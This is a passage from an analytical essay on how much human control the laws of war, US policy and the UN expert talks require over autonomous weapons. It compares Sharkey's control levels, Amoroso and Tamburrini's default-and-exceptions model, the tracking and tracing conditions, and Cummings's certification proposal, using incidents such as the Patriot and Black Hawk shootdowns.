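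Some lawyers read Article 57 as requiring an analysis without specifying who or what must carry it out. The wording partly undercuts this reading, since the article addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland likewise starts from the premise that people bear the burden of complying with the law. The law does not state how far a person must be able to intervene in an attack, but McFarland infers that people must at least be able to intervene enough to meet their existing obligations.

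The person responsible for an attack needs enough information about it and the weapon's behaviour, and enough ability to change that behaviour as circumstances change. McFarland does not think this requirement is absolute. Armed forces already use missiles that nobody can steer after launch and mines that nobody watches, although mines are an awkward precedent because most states later banned anti-personnel mines. He proposes treating the duty as risk management, in which the responsible person watches for developments that would make a violation unacceptably likely and responds to them. He is especially worried about software that fails in situations its developers did not foresee, and about a "runaway failure" that nobody can stop.

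Under this approach, the minimum depends on how much could change between the last human decision and the strike. A missile that spends 90 seconds crossing empty sea towards a warship may need no further intervention. A drone that circles a village for six hours needs a good deal of it, because a school may finish for the day and the truck may change drivers. McFarland and Heller can both be right, since McFarland is concerned with who answers for an attack and Heller with who judges well. A commander could meet a personal legal duty by relying on a machine that was demonstrably better at identifying targets, much as commanders already rely on radar. The weakness of McFarland's minimum is that armies would assess the risk themselves, so two armies could reach opposite conclusions about the same drone.

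The ICRC takes a similar position. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of UN talks in Geneva that year, the ICRC says the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. In the ICRC's view this is not a new rule, because existing law already requires users to anticipate, direct and limit those effects.

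### The duties at each control level

The table applies the treaty to Sharkey's levels. It is an interpretation, as no legal text makes this match.

| Control level | Duty most at risk | When an attacker could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a human deliberates and attacks | Verifying the target, because the officer may lack information or misread it | The officer has a clear, current view and time to resolve doubts |
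| 2: a human chooses from a list | Choosing the target that endangers civilians least, because the list may omit it or rank it low | The officer can see what the list excludes and the likely civilian harm from each option |
| 3: a human approves one target | Verifying the target, because approval may replace checking | The officer sees the evidence, has time to examine it and can refuse freely |
| 4: a human can only veto | Treating people and objects as civilian in case of doubt | Nothing civilian could plausibly match the target, or the software reliably holds its fire in case of doubt |
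| 5: no human involvement | Cancelling or suspending the attack if circumstances change | The mission is short, the area contains no civilians, or the weapon can itself detect the change and stop |

The duty in the second row matters for software such as Maven, which reportedly ranked targets in Iran by importance. An officer who works down such a list may never compare two targets of similar value to see which has fewer people living next to it. The United States does not accept that this duty is absolute, but commanders who wanted to comply would need a different ranking or an extra column showing how many people live next to each target.

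Each level could be lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran blamed the strike on the school in Minab on insufficient verification, although people had probably approved it. By contrast, an automatic gun that shoots down shells over an empty sea may endanger no civilians. For the truck near the houses, the duties together suggest at least control level 3, with enough time and video to check. Nobody could have verified this truck before the drone took off, and there is no good evidence that software alone could verify it reliably.

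Much also depends on what counts as one attack. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but does not specify how many acts make up an attack. If sending the drone to the village is a single attack, the commander can carry out most of the duties in advance, but if each missile is a separate attack, somebody has to verify each target. Article 51 supports the narrower view in places where civilians live, because it forbids a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military targets in a town or village as one. At sea, a single decision could more plausibly cover a whole group of warships.

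### American policy

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and updated it in 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but contains no scale of levels. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that the amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a weapon. A system defending against drones might need less human input at the time of firing than an armed drone searching for targets in a city.

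The directive permits autonomous weapons, even at control level 5, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt from that review. The directive therefore treats some weapons at control level 4 more leniently than those at control level 5, but it does not otherwise rank the two levels.

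According to the Lieber Institute, American officials argue that existing law requires human judgment where it matters, that fixed standards would handicap American forces against enemies who don't have them, and that commanders remain accountable in any case. At the UN talks in March 2026, they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reports that many delegations considered this wording too weak to protect civilians.

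The Lieber Institute's article argues that the American standard is workable for short engagements but is unlikely to hold up in a long campaign with thousands of machine-generated targets. Citing the reports about Lavender, it warns that "appropriate" judgment could become nominal oversight. It recommends minimum review procedures and tiered control requirements for the riskiest functions, which would bring American policy closer to a scale like Sharkey's.

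The 2023 update still appears to be the current version. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called in July for its definitions to be updated. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would require weapons to let people understand, supervise and stop the use of force. It would also require records of how the software selected targets and what the operators did, which would help investigators determine how closely anyone had checked.

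One of the bill's strongest requirements is that operators be able to supervise and intervene "when appropriate given system design", but a manufacturer could argue that intervention is not appropriate for a weapon designed to work without it. The bill also sets out how to certify weapons that select and engage targets without human supervision, so it would regulate control level 5, not prohibit it.

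### The UN text

Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) has spent years discussing what a future agreement might contain. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round. The December version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that in January the chair moved human control from the part of the draft that restated existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons.

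By the time the experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the phrase had become "control and human judgment". The new order matters because "human" now clearly describes only the judgment. Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could, in its view, suggest continuous human control while the weapon was operating. Britain also supported it, arguing that human control is only one of the kinds of control an armed force needs. Human Rights Watch asked for wording that attached "human" to both terms in its statement to the same session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Greece was willing to accept the new phrase because it thought the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

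Delegates also disagreed over when control has to be possible. One proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Canada thought people could exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack. Bangladesh worried that indirect control could become merely remote or procedural.

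The draft measures the experts debated that week would have limited the types of target and the area and time in which a weapon could operate, among other things. The ICRC pointed out that the measures set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or duration, and insisted that states must treat all of them as a minimum. But Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Commanders could therefore meet many of them before launch, at any level of control.

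The report describes an autonomous weapon more precisely. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded before the report's adoption that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that understanding, a Patriot battery could fit the description even while its crew approved every launch, because it can also fire automatically.

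The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that people have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. A weapon falls within the description if people choose only a category and the weapon decides which objects belong to it. Missiles fired at an identified line of tanks would presumably fall outside the description, as in Amoroso and Tamburrini's analysis. A Brimstone missile searching a kill box for any tank, which they had left as a borderline case, would fall within it.

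Turkey supported the report on the understanding that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. It also denied that the wording reflected settled customary law binding on states outside Protocol I. At a meeting the following week, Russia said that states should choose their own forms of control, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced major last-minute changes, including the deletion of important paragraphs.

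The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that a future treaty prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. An object that is military only because of its current use may stop being a lawful target before the weapon arrives, as when a civilian bus drops off the soldiers it was carrying. An earlier draft included this limit, but the chair's July version left it out.

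Under the ICRC's proposals, an autonomous weapon could not attack the truck near the houses even if it was carrying rifles, because a truck is not military by nature. The weapon could attack a tank if the other rules allowed it. Restricting targets by their nature would provide much of the protection that Sharkey expects from the control level, and an inspector could check a target's nature more easily than whether an officer had deliberated.

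### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, the states party to the convention agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations on rules to limit or prevent killing without human control, but ABC News reports that the proposal did not succeed. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any of these three could have blocked a stronger outcome.

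None of these texts prescribes a control level. Protocol I sets duties, the American directive calls for appropriate judgment, and the experts' report calls for control and human judgment without specifying how much of either. The new talks could still produce a minimum, but a general requirement of control level 3 would face Singapore's objection about air defence. States would probably have to exempt defences against missiles and shells, as the Böll report did in 2018, and agree on how to keep that exemption from covering weapons that attack people or vehicles on the ground.

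## Which level would meaningful human control require?

Because the law prescribes no level of control, campaigners, governments and scholars have tried to derive one from the phrase "meaningful human control". Some conclude that an officer must choose every target, others that a commander can meet the requirement hours before the weapon finds a target.

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy, established the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate. A minister had promised that weapons would always be under human control. Yet the Ministry of Defence had written in its 2011 doctrine that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be legal. Article 36 wanted the government to explain what the promised control consisted of. It proposed that for each attack, the people involved should know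 the target area, the mission, the weapon's likely effects and the reason for suggesting a particular target. It also proposed that a human should start the attack by a positive action, and that those who assess the information and carry out the attack should answer for the outcome.

This standard excludes control level 5, because Article 36 considered it clearly insufficient for a human to set a weapon's parameters in advance. It probably excludes level 4 as well, since a human who can only veto an attack takes no positive action against the target. But an officer at level 3 could meet all three requirements if they knew why the software had proposed a target before approving it. The original demand was therefore looser than the one Sharkey made in 2018.

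*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini found an earlier use in a 2001–02 article on future warfare, so Article 36 may be better credited with turning the phrase into a legal demand.

The vagueness of "meaningful human control" helped the term spread. People with no technical training could discuss it, and diplomats could use it without predicting how robots would develop. UNIDIR thought that states might never need to define it precisely, since treaties already forbid weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering" without defining that term. *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) similarly compares it to the right to life, which states could endorse before they agreed about abortion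 or capital punishment.

Crootof imagines three states that all support meaningful human control. One requires informed human approval of each action (level 3), the second requires only a veto (level 4), and the third considers the original programming sufficient (level 5). One can therefore infer almost nothing about the level a government wants from its support for the phrase. The Dutch government has noted that there is no consensus on what the phrase means, and has listed rival terms such as "sufficient human control" and "responsible governance". According to Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, people still often call the phrase vague and impractical.

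### The same level for every attack

Sharkey gives the strictest of the well-known answers. He would require control level 1 for every attack, or level 2 if the officer deliberates about each target and can reject the whole list. His five conditions closely follow three that his committee, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, presented to governments in May 2014. Crootof objects that these conditions would outlaw many accepted weapons. Drawing on a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, she points out that soldiers have lacked a perfect view of the target since the catapult, and that even a thrown rock can't be called back.

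Crootof also fears that requiring human control could endanger civilians. A commander might have to choose between a precision-guided missile and a crewed bomber. The missile may need less explosive force, which would spare people nearby, even if nobody can abort it in flight. She would therefore rule out any reading of "meaningful human control" that weakened the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution, and any definition that put human control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians.

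The committee has a reply to the part of her objection about weapons that shoot down missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, quote a passage from the same 2014 statement about weapons that "sense and react to military objects". These weapons have a fixed base (which may be a ship), repeat a small set of programmed actions in uncluttered surroundings, and have a human watching who can shut them down. The committee apparently did not mean to hold them to the same conditions, which would mean that its standard was never quite uniform.

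Precision-guided missiles are a harder case for Sharkey. A human may choose the target with great care, which satisfies control level 1, but the missile fails his condition that someone be able to abort the attack. He could relax that condition for short flights, when little can change. The standard would then depend on the weapon and the circumstances as well as who chose the target.

### Control during planning

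The Dutch government took nearly the opposite position. In 2015 its advisers on international affairs and international law published a joint report, *Autonomous weapon systems*, which distinguished two loops. The narrow loop covers selecting and attacking a specific target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, which in NATO runs from the commander's objectives through choosing targets and forces to assessing the results.

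The advisers defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching preset criteria and that nobody can stop after launch. No human takes part in its narrow loop. In its response of March 2016, the Dutch government placed humans in the wider loop because they program the criteria and decide to use the weapon. The advisers expected commanders to know when the weapon's behaviour would be uncertain, to keep it out of unsuitable situations, and to answer for the consequences if they failed to do so. This view allows control level 5 on Sharkey's scale.

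In the Dutch parliament, the green party GroenLinks objected that humans should be at least "on the loop", which would mean control level 4. The Dutch government replied that people have meaningful control over autonomous weapons if they use them responsibly. It rejected only "fully autonomous" weapons, which no human controls. That may not rule out much, because Article 36 had observed three years earlier that nobody expected even a fully autonomous weapon to operate without a human setting some of its parameters.

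In 2021 the Dutch government still held that people must always be in the wider loop. In a December 2021 update, also called *Autonomous weapon systems*, the advisers urged the government to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and regulation of semi-autonomous ones. In its reply, the Dutch government (2022) noted that the advisers also accepted that the country needed partially autonomous weapons for its security.

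The case for control in the wider loop is strongest for fixed targets. Planners can spend days assessing a bridge with analysts and lawyers, whereas an officer watching a screen may have seconds. But the school in Minab was also a fixed target, and planning depends on accurate information. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that planning can provide some control in deliberate targeting. They argue that in dynamic targeting it leaves the state with no means of carrying out its duty to protect civilians once the weapon is on its way. They report that the ICRC told governments in 2019 that control in the wider loop did not meet the law's requirements.

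Armies distinguish strategic, operational and tactical decisions, and individual attacks belong to the tactical level. In the 2016 briefing *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 argue that a general's orders for a campaign therefore cannot supply the control that each attack needs, and that a weapon must not move from one attack to the next without a human order. They also worry that armies with autonomous weapons will stretch the word "attack" to cover longer and wider missions, until a single decision made far in advance seems to satisfy the law.

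### Three roles and a default

Amoroso and Tamburrini think both answers fail because each applies one formula to every weapon. They start by asking what purpose a human should serve, and identify three roles.

The human's first role is to be a "fail-safe actor", who prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. Software makes different mistakes from people. Researchers have fooled image classifiers into labelling a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle, mistakes that hardly any soldier would make. A person might therefore catch some of the software's errors even if it made fewer overall than a person would.

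The second role is to be an "accountability attractor", someone a court can hold criminally responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander whose weapon does something unforeseeable may have had neither. Crootof doubts that human control can close this gap. An operator could make an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon that then behaves unexpectedly, and nobody would have acted wilfully. She would instead make states liable for "war torts" and have them compensate the victims. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation cannot replace punishment because the two serve different purposes. Someone who chose the target is easier to prosecute than someone who switched on a machine, but the role can go unfilled at any level of control. In Kabul, the inquiry found no violation of the laws of war even though people had chosen the car.

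In the third role, the human is a "moral agency enactor", who ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property. It protects combatants as well as civilians. Unlike the first role, it would matter even if machines never hit the wrong person. The philosopher Susanne Burri objects that a robot which kills according to its program shows no more disrespect than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that a decision to kill involves more than checking that the target is legitimate, since a soldier can also decide to spare a lawful target.

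To protect all three roles, they propose control level 1 or 2 as the default for every weapon. A lower level of human control is acceptable only if states have agreed on an exception in the form of an "if-then" rule. The "if" part describes three sets of properties:

- what the mission is, including whether it is defensive, whether people planned the attack in advance, and whether the targets are people or have people inside;
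- where it takes place, including how quickly the situation could change and whether civilians or friendly forces are present;
- how the weapon works, especially whether it loiters, learns or operates in a swarm, all of which can make it less predictable.

The "then" part gives the control level. For example, if a weapon defends only against objects with nobody aboard and operates in a structured setting (one that is predictable and uncluttered), then level 4 is enough. The table lists the exceptions they consider defensible.

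| Situation | Least human control allowed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anything without an agreed exception | Level 2 | Default |
| Planned attack on a known military target | Level 3 | People chose the target earlier, and someone now confirms that nothing relevant has changed |
| Attack on people or crewed vehicles in a structured area without civilians, such as the high seas | Level 3 | Someone can check whether the people there have surrendered or are wounded |
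| Defence against incoming missiles and shells | Level 4 | Choosing or approving each shot could take too long |

They reject control level 5, unless the limits on area and time are so tight that a human in effect makes the targeting decision. Loitering, learning and swarming always count in favour of levels 1 and 2. In 2020 Amoroso and Tamburrini added that level 3 could help where a poor data link made levels 1 and 2 impractical, since approving a target requires less bandwidth than choosing one. They allowed this only for the two situations in the table that already qualify for level 3.

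The exception for level 4 has become narrower. The summary of their 2019 report allowed level 4 for weapons defending sites or vehicles with people inside, and the main text allowed it for weapons with "exclusively defensive functions". A sentry gun that shoots people approaching a base could fit either description, but the report also required at least level 3 for weapons that attack people, so its rules conflicted. In 2020 they restricted level 4 to defence against objects, and kept that restriction in 2021. A robot sentry on the South Korean border would therefore need a human's approval for each attack. The 2020 version also accepted level 4 for Trophy, an Israeli system that protects armoured vehicles by shooting down anti-tank missiles, but not in places with many civilians.

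Even the narrower rule needs care because it depends on what a weapon is meant to hit. A Patriot set to engage only ballistic missiles would qualify on that basis, but a Patriot set that way destroyed the F/A-18 in 2003. The rule's condition about the weapon's surroundings has to exclude such cases, since airspace full of friendly aircraft is cluttered.

### Four weapons under the rules

The next table applies the three approaches to four weapons. The verdicts are partly interpretation, because none of the approaches includes a verdict on every weapon.

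| Weapon | Sharkey's standard | Dutch wider loop | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in missile defence on a ship | Fails, unless exempt as a defensive system | Acceptable | Acceptable at control level 4 |
| Missile locked on a chosen target | Meets level 1, but may fail the condition on aborting | Acceptable | Acceptable at level 1 |
| Brimstone searching a designated area | Fails | Acceptable if the commander can foresee what it will hit | No exception, though they call it borderline |
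| Loitering Harpy | Fails | Acceptable on the same condition, which is much harder to meet | Unacceptable |

A gun such as the American Phalanx or the Dutch Goalkeeper satisfies the "what" part of the rule because nobody is aboard an incoming missile. On the open sea it also satisfies the "where" part, and it does not loiter or learn. In a busy harbour, the same gun would no longer qualify for the exception. The default would then require a human to choose each target, which would be too slow, so the captain would have to switch off the automatic mode or break the rule.

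With a typical fire-and-forget missile, a pilot picks out a tank and the missile's seeker locks on to it. After launch, the missile tracks the tank and corrects its own course while the pilot flies away. The automation only carries out the pilot's choice of target, so the attack is at control level 1, which the default allows.

Cummings, who flew F/A-18s for the US Navy before she studied automation, describes a less clear case in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019). Her job was to get close to an enemy aircraft, give a radar-guided missile an initial guess at the aircraft's position, and fire. Once the missile had locked on, she could turn and leave. She had chosen the target, so this also looks like level 1, provided the missile could not lock on to a different aircraft nearby.

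The same doubt explains Amoroso and Tamburrini's verdict on Brimstone. They see a missing link between the operator's decision and the tank the missile hits, but not in the salvo fired at a line of tanks, which they place at level 1, even though the missile picks the individual tank in both cases. The difference must be that in the salvo a human has identified every tank that a missile might pick.

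That distinction is sensible, but an attack on a box drawn on a map could fall on either side of it. Suppose an operator watches a line of tanks on live video, draws a tight box around it and fires at once. The operator has seen everything in the box that could match the missile's criteria, so the attack should count as level 1. Suppose instead that the last picture of the area is ten minutes old. A vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could have arrived from nearly seven kilometres away, and nobody would have identified it. Amoroso and Tamburrini's reasoning is consistent if the test is whether the missile could hit something that no human has identified, but not if every designated area fails automatically, because their own exception for tight limits on area and time would cover the first attack.

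The Harpy fails this test by a wide margin. It is an Israeli drone that can circle for up to nine hours, looking for radar signals, and then dive on their source. Even if it hardly ever mistakes a civilian object for an air-defence radar, it could cause unlawful harm by correctly identifying and attacking a mobile radar that the enemy had parked beside a hospital while the drone was in the air. Over the sea or an empty desert, states could perhaps agree on level 3, in which a person approves the dive. That would need a working data link, and one attraction of such weapons is that they can work without one. UNIDIR suggested another possibility, a time limit after which a system must return to direct human control, but questioned how anyone would verify this for a weapon beyond communication range.

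### Objections to the default

The default treats control level 2 as safe and level 3 as an exception because Amoroso and Tamburrini expect an officer who can only approve or reject a proposal to suffer from automation bias. The experiments on lists and recommendations give this distinction little support, since a ranked list misled people much as a single suggestion did. Amoroso and Tamburrini could answer that, besides control levels, their model requires training about the weapon's limits, displays that people can understand, and an explanation of why the software proposes a target. In 2019 they acknowledged that most neural networks could not provide such explanations, and concluded that weapons relying on those networks were incompatible with meaningful human control.

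Negotiating the exceptions would also be difficult. If treaty members had to agree on each one by consensus, a single government could block an exception for a safe weapon, or stay out of the treaty and use a dangerous one. The United States agrees that no single level suits every context, but prefers to leave the judgment to each state. Amoroso and Tamburrini respond that the criteria for national reviews would differ between countries, and that a government could change its own from year to year. Their default at least puts the burden of persuasion on the state that wants less human control, whereas the ICRC's proposals put it elsewhere by prohibiting certain weapons and permitting the rest within limits.

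### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define meaningful human control without using levels. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons. They extend this theory to people and machines working together, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

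The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the appearance of children would give a commander good reason to stop an attack, the system must stop when children appear, whether a person or a program makes that happen. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to appreciate that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

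A human decision does not guarantee that either the tracking or the tracing condition is met. When the tactical director in Iraq ordered the launchers to "ready", the Patriot fired although he wanted it to wait, so its behaviour did not track his reasons. He also did not understand what his order would do, so tracing failed too unless somebody else in the chain understood it. The Harpy fails the tracking condition if it dives on a radar beside a hospital. A more capable weapon that detected the hospital and held its fire could satisfy that condition at control level 5.

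This approach explains why an officer who clicks "approve" without looking has so little control. It is harder to turn into a rule, because an inspector would need to know how the system would behave in many situations that have not happened. It is also unclear whose reasons should count when a pilot, a general and a minister want different things. Kozlovski (2025) also points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that reasons do not always favour one option. Suppose destroying a rocket launcher now would endanger two bystanders, while waiting would endanger a platoon. If neither choice is clearly better, a weapon that fires and a weapon that waits may both be tracking the commander's reasons. An army could program the weapon to ask a person in such cases, but the weapon would first have to recognise those cases.

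Tracking also conflicts with Amoroso and Tamburrini's view at a deeper level. Their third role requires a moral agent to make the decision to kill, but under tracking a machine could make it, as long as the decision follows human reasons.

### Certifying the weapon instead

Cummings would give up the search for the right amount of human control. She calls the concept "illusory" at the end of her IEEE Technology and Society Magazine essay, and instead proposes "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. First, senior decision-makers would certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Second, the manufacturer and the armed forces would prove that the weapon can identify and attack such a target better than a human could in similar circumstances, with safeguards against hacking.

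A 1994 disaster illustrates Cummings's reasoning. American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but a colleague on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighter pilots did not know this. Investigators in one inquiry counted 130 human errors. Although the pilots identified the target and fired the missiles themselves, Cummings sees little that was meaningful about their control under such pressure.

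In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The bomb hit the location planners had chosen, but they had used faulty maps to locate the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away, and reviewers had missed the mistake. Cummings concludes that for fixed targets, the most important control is the final approval of the target, after which a missile such as the Tomahawk can do the rest more accurately than a pilot. This is close to the Dutch position but adds a performance test for the weapon.

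In 2019 she judged that computer vision was far too unreliable for weapons that hunt moving targets, partly because it failed to recognise ordinary vehicles lying on their sides, which are common on a battlefield. That judgment is now seven years old, but her proposal does not depend on it, because better software would be more likely to pass. She thinks armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon if it proved superior to humans. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability, so that someone other than the operator would have a reason to worry about accidents.

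The proposal's weak point is the test. Cummings admits that engineers did not know how to predict when a vision system would misidentify something. An enemy would also look for situations that the testers had missed. The standard "better than a human" is ambiguous, because the captain of the Sides judged the Iranian airliner correctly and the crew of the Vincennes did not. A test also helps only if someone acts on the result, and the US Army had not trained its Patriot crews to expect the errors that its own tests had revealed.

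Certification and human control are easier to combine than Cummings suggests. Roff and Moyes also ask for predictable and reliable technology, and a performance test could provide the evidence for Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions. The positions conflict only if a weapon passes the test and someone still insists that a human choose the target.

### Could human choice cost civilian lives?

In an example with invented figures, officers wrongly attack civilians in six cases out of 100 when they choose their own targets, and a certified weapon does so in three. If such a weapon existed, a strict default of human choice would lead to civilian deaths that using the weapon would have prevented, which would violate Crootof's floor.

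Amoroso and Tamburrini can reply that a human might still catch some of the machine's three mistakes. At control level 3, an officer can only approve or refuse what the software proposes, so the officer cannot add a wrong attack. That restriction matters when applying Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people tend to worsen the decisions of an AI that outperforms them, which seems to count against the reply. If the officer catches one of the three mistakes, two remain, and if the officer catches none, the result is the same as at level 5. But a wrongly refused target may be a rocket launcher that goes on to kill people, and commanders may accept less accurate software if they expect reviewers to correct it.

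On these assumptions, the danger to civilians comes from requiring control levels 1 and 2, where the officer may pick a target that the software would have rejected. Level 3 would keep a human decision in each attack while using the better machine. Amoroso and Tamburrini's model could allow this through a new exception. However, states would have to agree on that exception, and they have only just decided to develop rules for these weapons after discussing them in Geneva since 2014.

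The model already has an exception for missile defence, where slow approval can cause deaths. For attacks on people, if machines come to distinguish civilians from combatants better than humans do, the argument for levels 1 and 2 would rest mainly on the two roles that do not depend on accuracy. Someone might reasonably hold that a human should choose who dies, or that a court should be able to identify the person who chose. But anyone who defends the default on those grounds will then have to say how many additional civilian deaths they would accept to keep it.

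## Can one scale describe a decision to use force?

Sharkey, the Dutch government, and Amoroso and Tamburrini disagree about how much human control a weapon like the Harpy needs, but their answers all fit on Sharkey's scale. The scale helps only if an attack has a single level of control. Many attacks involve dozens of people and several programs, so it is often unclear whose part the level describes.

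### Decisions made before take-off

Merel Ekelhof (2018) argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that people who debate autonomous weapons focus too much on the moment of firing. Ekelhof, a Dutch lawyer, attended targeting courses and war games and spoke to more than fifty practitioners. She describes a NATO process in which people make most of the choices much earlier.

NATO's highest political body, the North Atlantic Council, first sets the objectives and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military stores. The process then has six phases:

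1. The commander of the operation turns the objectives into tasks.
2. Staff look for particular targets. They study how, say, the enemy's air defences work as a system, which can take months, and then check the intelligence and the law. A board that includes legal and political advisers discusses the candidates, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends each one.
3. Staff match the targets with weapons and estimate the harm to civilians.
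4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units.
5. The units plan and carry out the attacks.
6. Staff assess the results.

A pilot may have very little left to decide. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Ekelhof's post for the ICRC's blog, describes an F-16 on its way to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot has a file with the compound's coordinates, the recommended bombs and an estimate that the risk to civilians is low. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to where the bomb can reach the compound, and presses a switch when the computer suggests the best moment. The bomb then steers itself by satellite. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or consider whether the attack is legal.

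This attack is hard to assign a control level. The commander and staff deliberated about the compound, which suggests level 1, but they did so before take-off, and the pilot released the bomb without deliberating. Levels 2 to 5 do not fit either, because no program listed or selected the compound. If software had proposed the compound to the staff in phase 2, the attack would have been at level 2 or 3, even though nothing in the cockpit would have looked different.

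For this reason, Ekelhof would rather discuss autonomous targeting than autonomous weapons. She reports that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting, and programs such as Lavender and Maven belong to that part. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, similarly concluded from recent battlefield experience that control over the trigger pull alone will not protect civilians adequately, and that armed forces also need safeguards in targeting, policy and testing.

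A defender of the scale can reply that it should be applied to one decision at a time, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did with their four stages. On that reading, the choice of the compound was at control level 1. But somebody should also have decided whether the compound was still a lawful target when the bomb fell, and nobody did, because nobody could see it. Applying the scale this way reveals the missing decision, which is easy to overlook in Ekelhof's description of control as "distributed". Many people presumably handled the target list that included the school in Minab, and none of them corrected the old label.

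Ekelhof's account also fits some attacks better than others. It covers planned attacks by Western forces and leaves out self-defence. She warns that if an operation begins with few prepared targets, the force may use them up within days or weeks and then mostly react to events. On such missions a pilot may not know the type of target. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned her research, which supports their government's view that much human control lies in the wider loop. But the wider loop offers less control when there has been little time to plan.

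### Two missions at the same level

Sharkey's levels describe who chooses a target but set no limit on how many targets a weapon may attack, over what area or for how long.

The table compares two invented missions at control level 5. In one, a ship's gun fires automatically at fast incoming objects, and the crew has no time to veto a shot. In the other, a group of loitering munitions searches for military trucks.

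| | Ship's gun | Loitering munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Control level | 5 | 5 |
| Number of weapons | 1 | 20 |
| Area | 13 square kilometres of open sea | 400 square kilometres of farms and villages |
| Duration | 10 minutes | 6 hours |
| Civilian objects the sensors examine, on average | 0.01 | 2,000 |
| Chance of mistaking each one for a target | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrong attacks to expect | 0.00001 | 2 |

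The last row comes from a simple product:

wrong attacks to expect = civilian objects examined × chance of mistaking each one

On average, the munitions would make 200,000 times as many wrong attacks as the gun, even though both have the same control level and software error rate. The whole difference comes from where the commander sends the weapons and how long they stay there.

This might not trouble Sharkey, because he rejects control level 5. But the problem also arises at level 3, which Amoroso and Tamburrini allow for some attacks. Suppose a program selects a single truck and one officer approves the strike. Another officer gives one approval, valid until midnight, for strikes on 40 vehicles that the program has found across a district. Both decisions are at control level 3. If the program is wrong about one vehicle in ten and neither officer notices a mistake, the first approval leads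 to an average of 0.1 wrong attacks and the second to an average of four. By midnight, some of the 40 vehicles may also have new drivers or be parked in a town.

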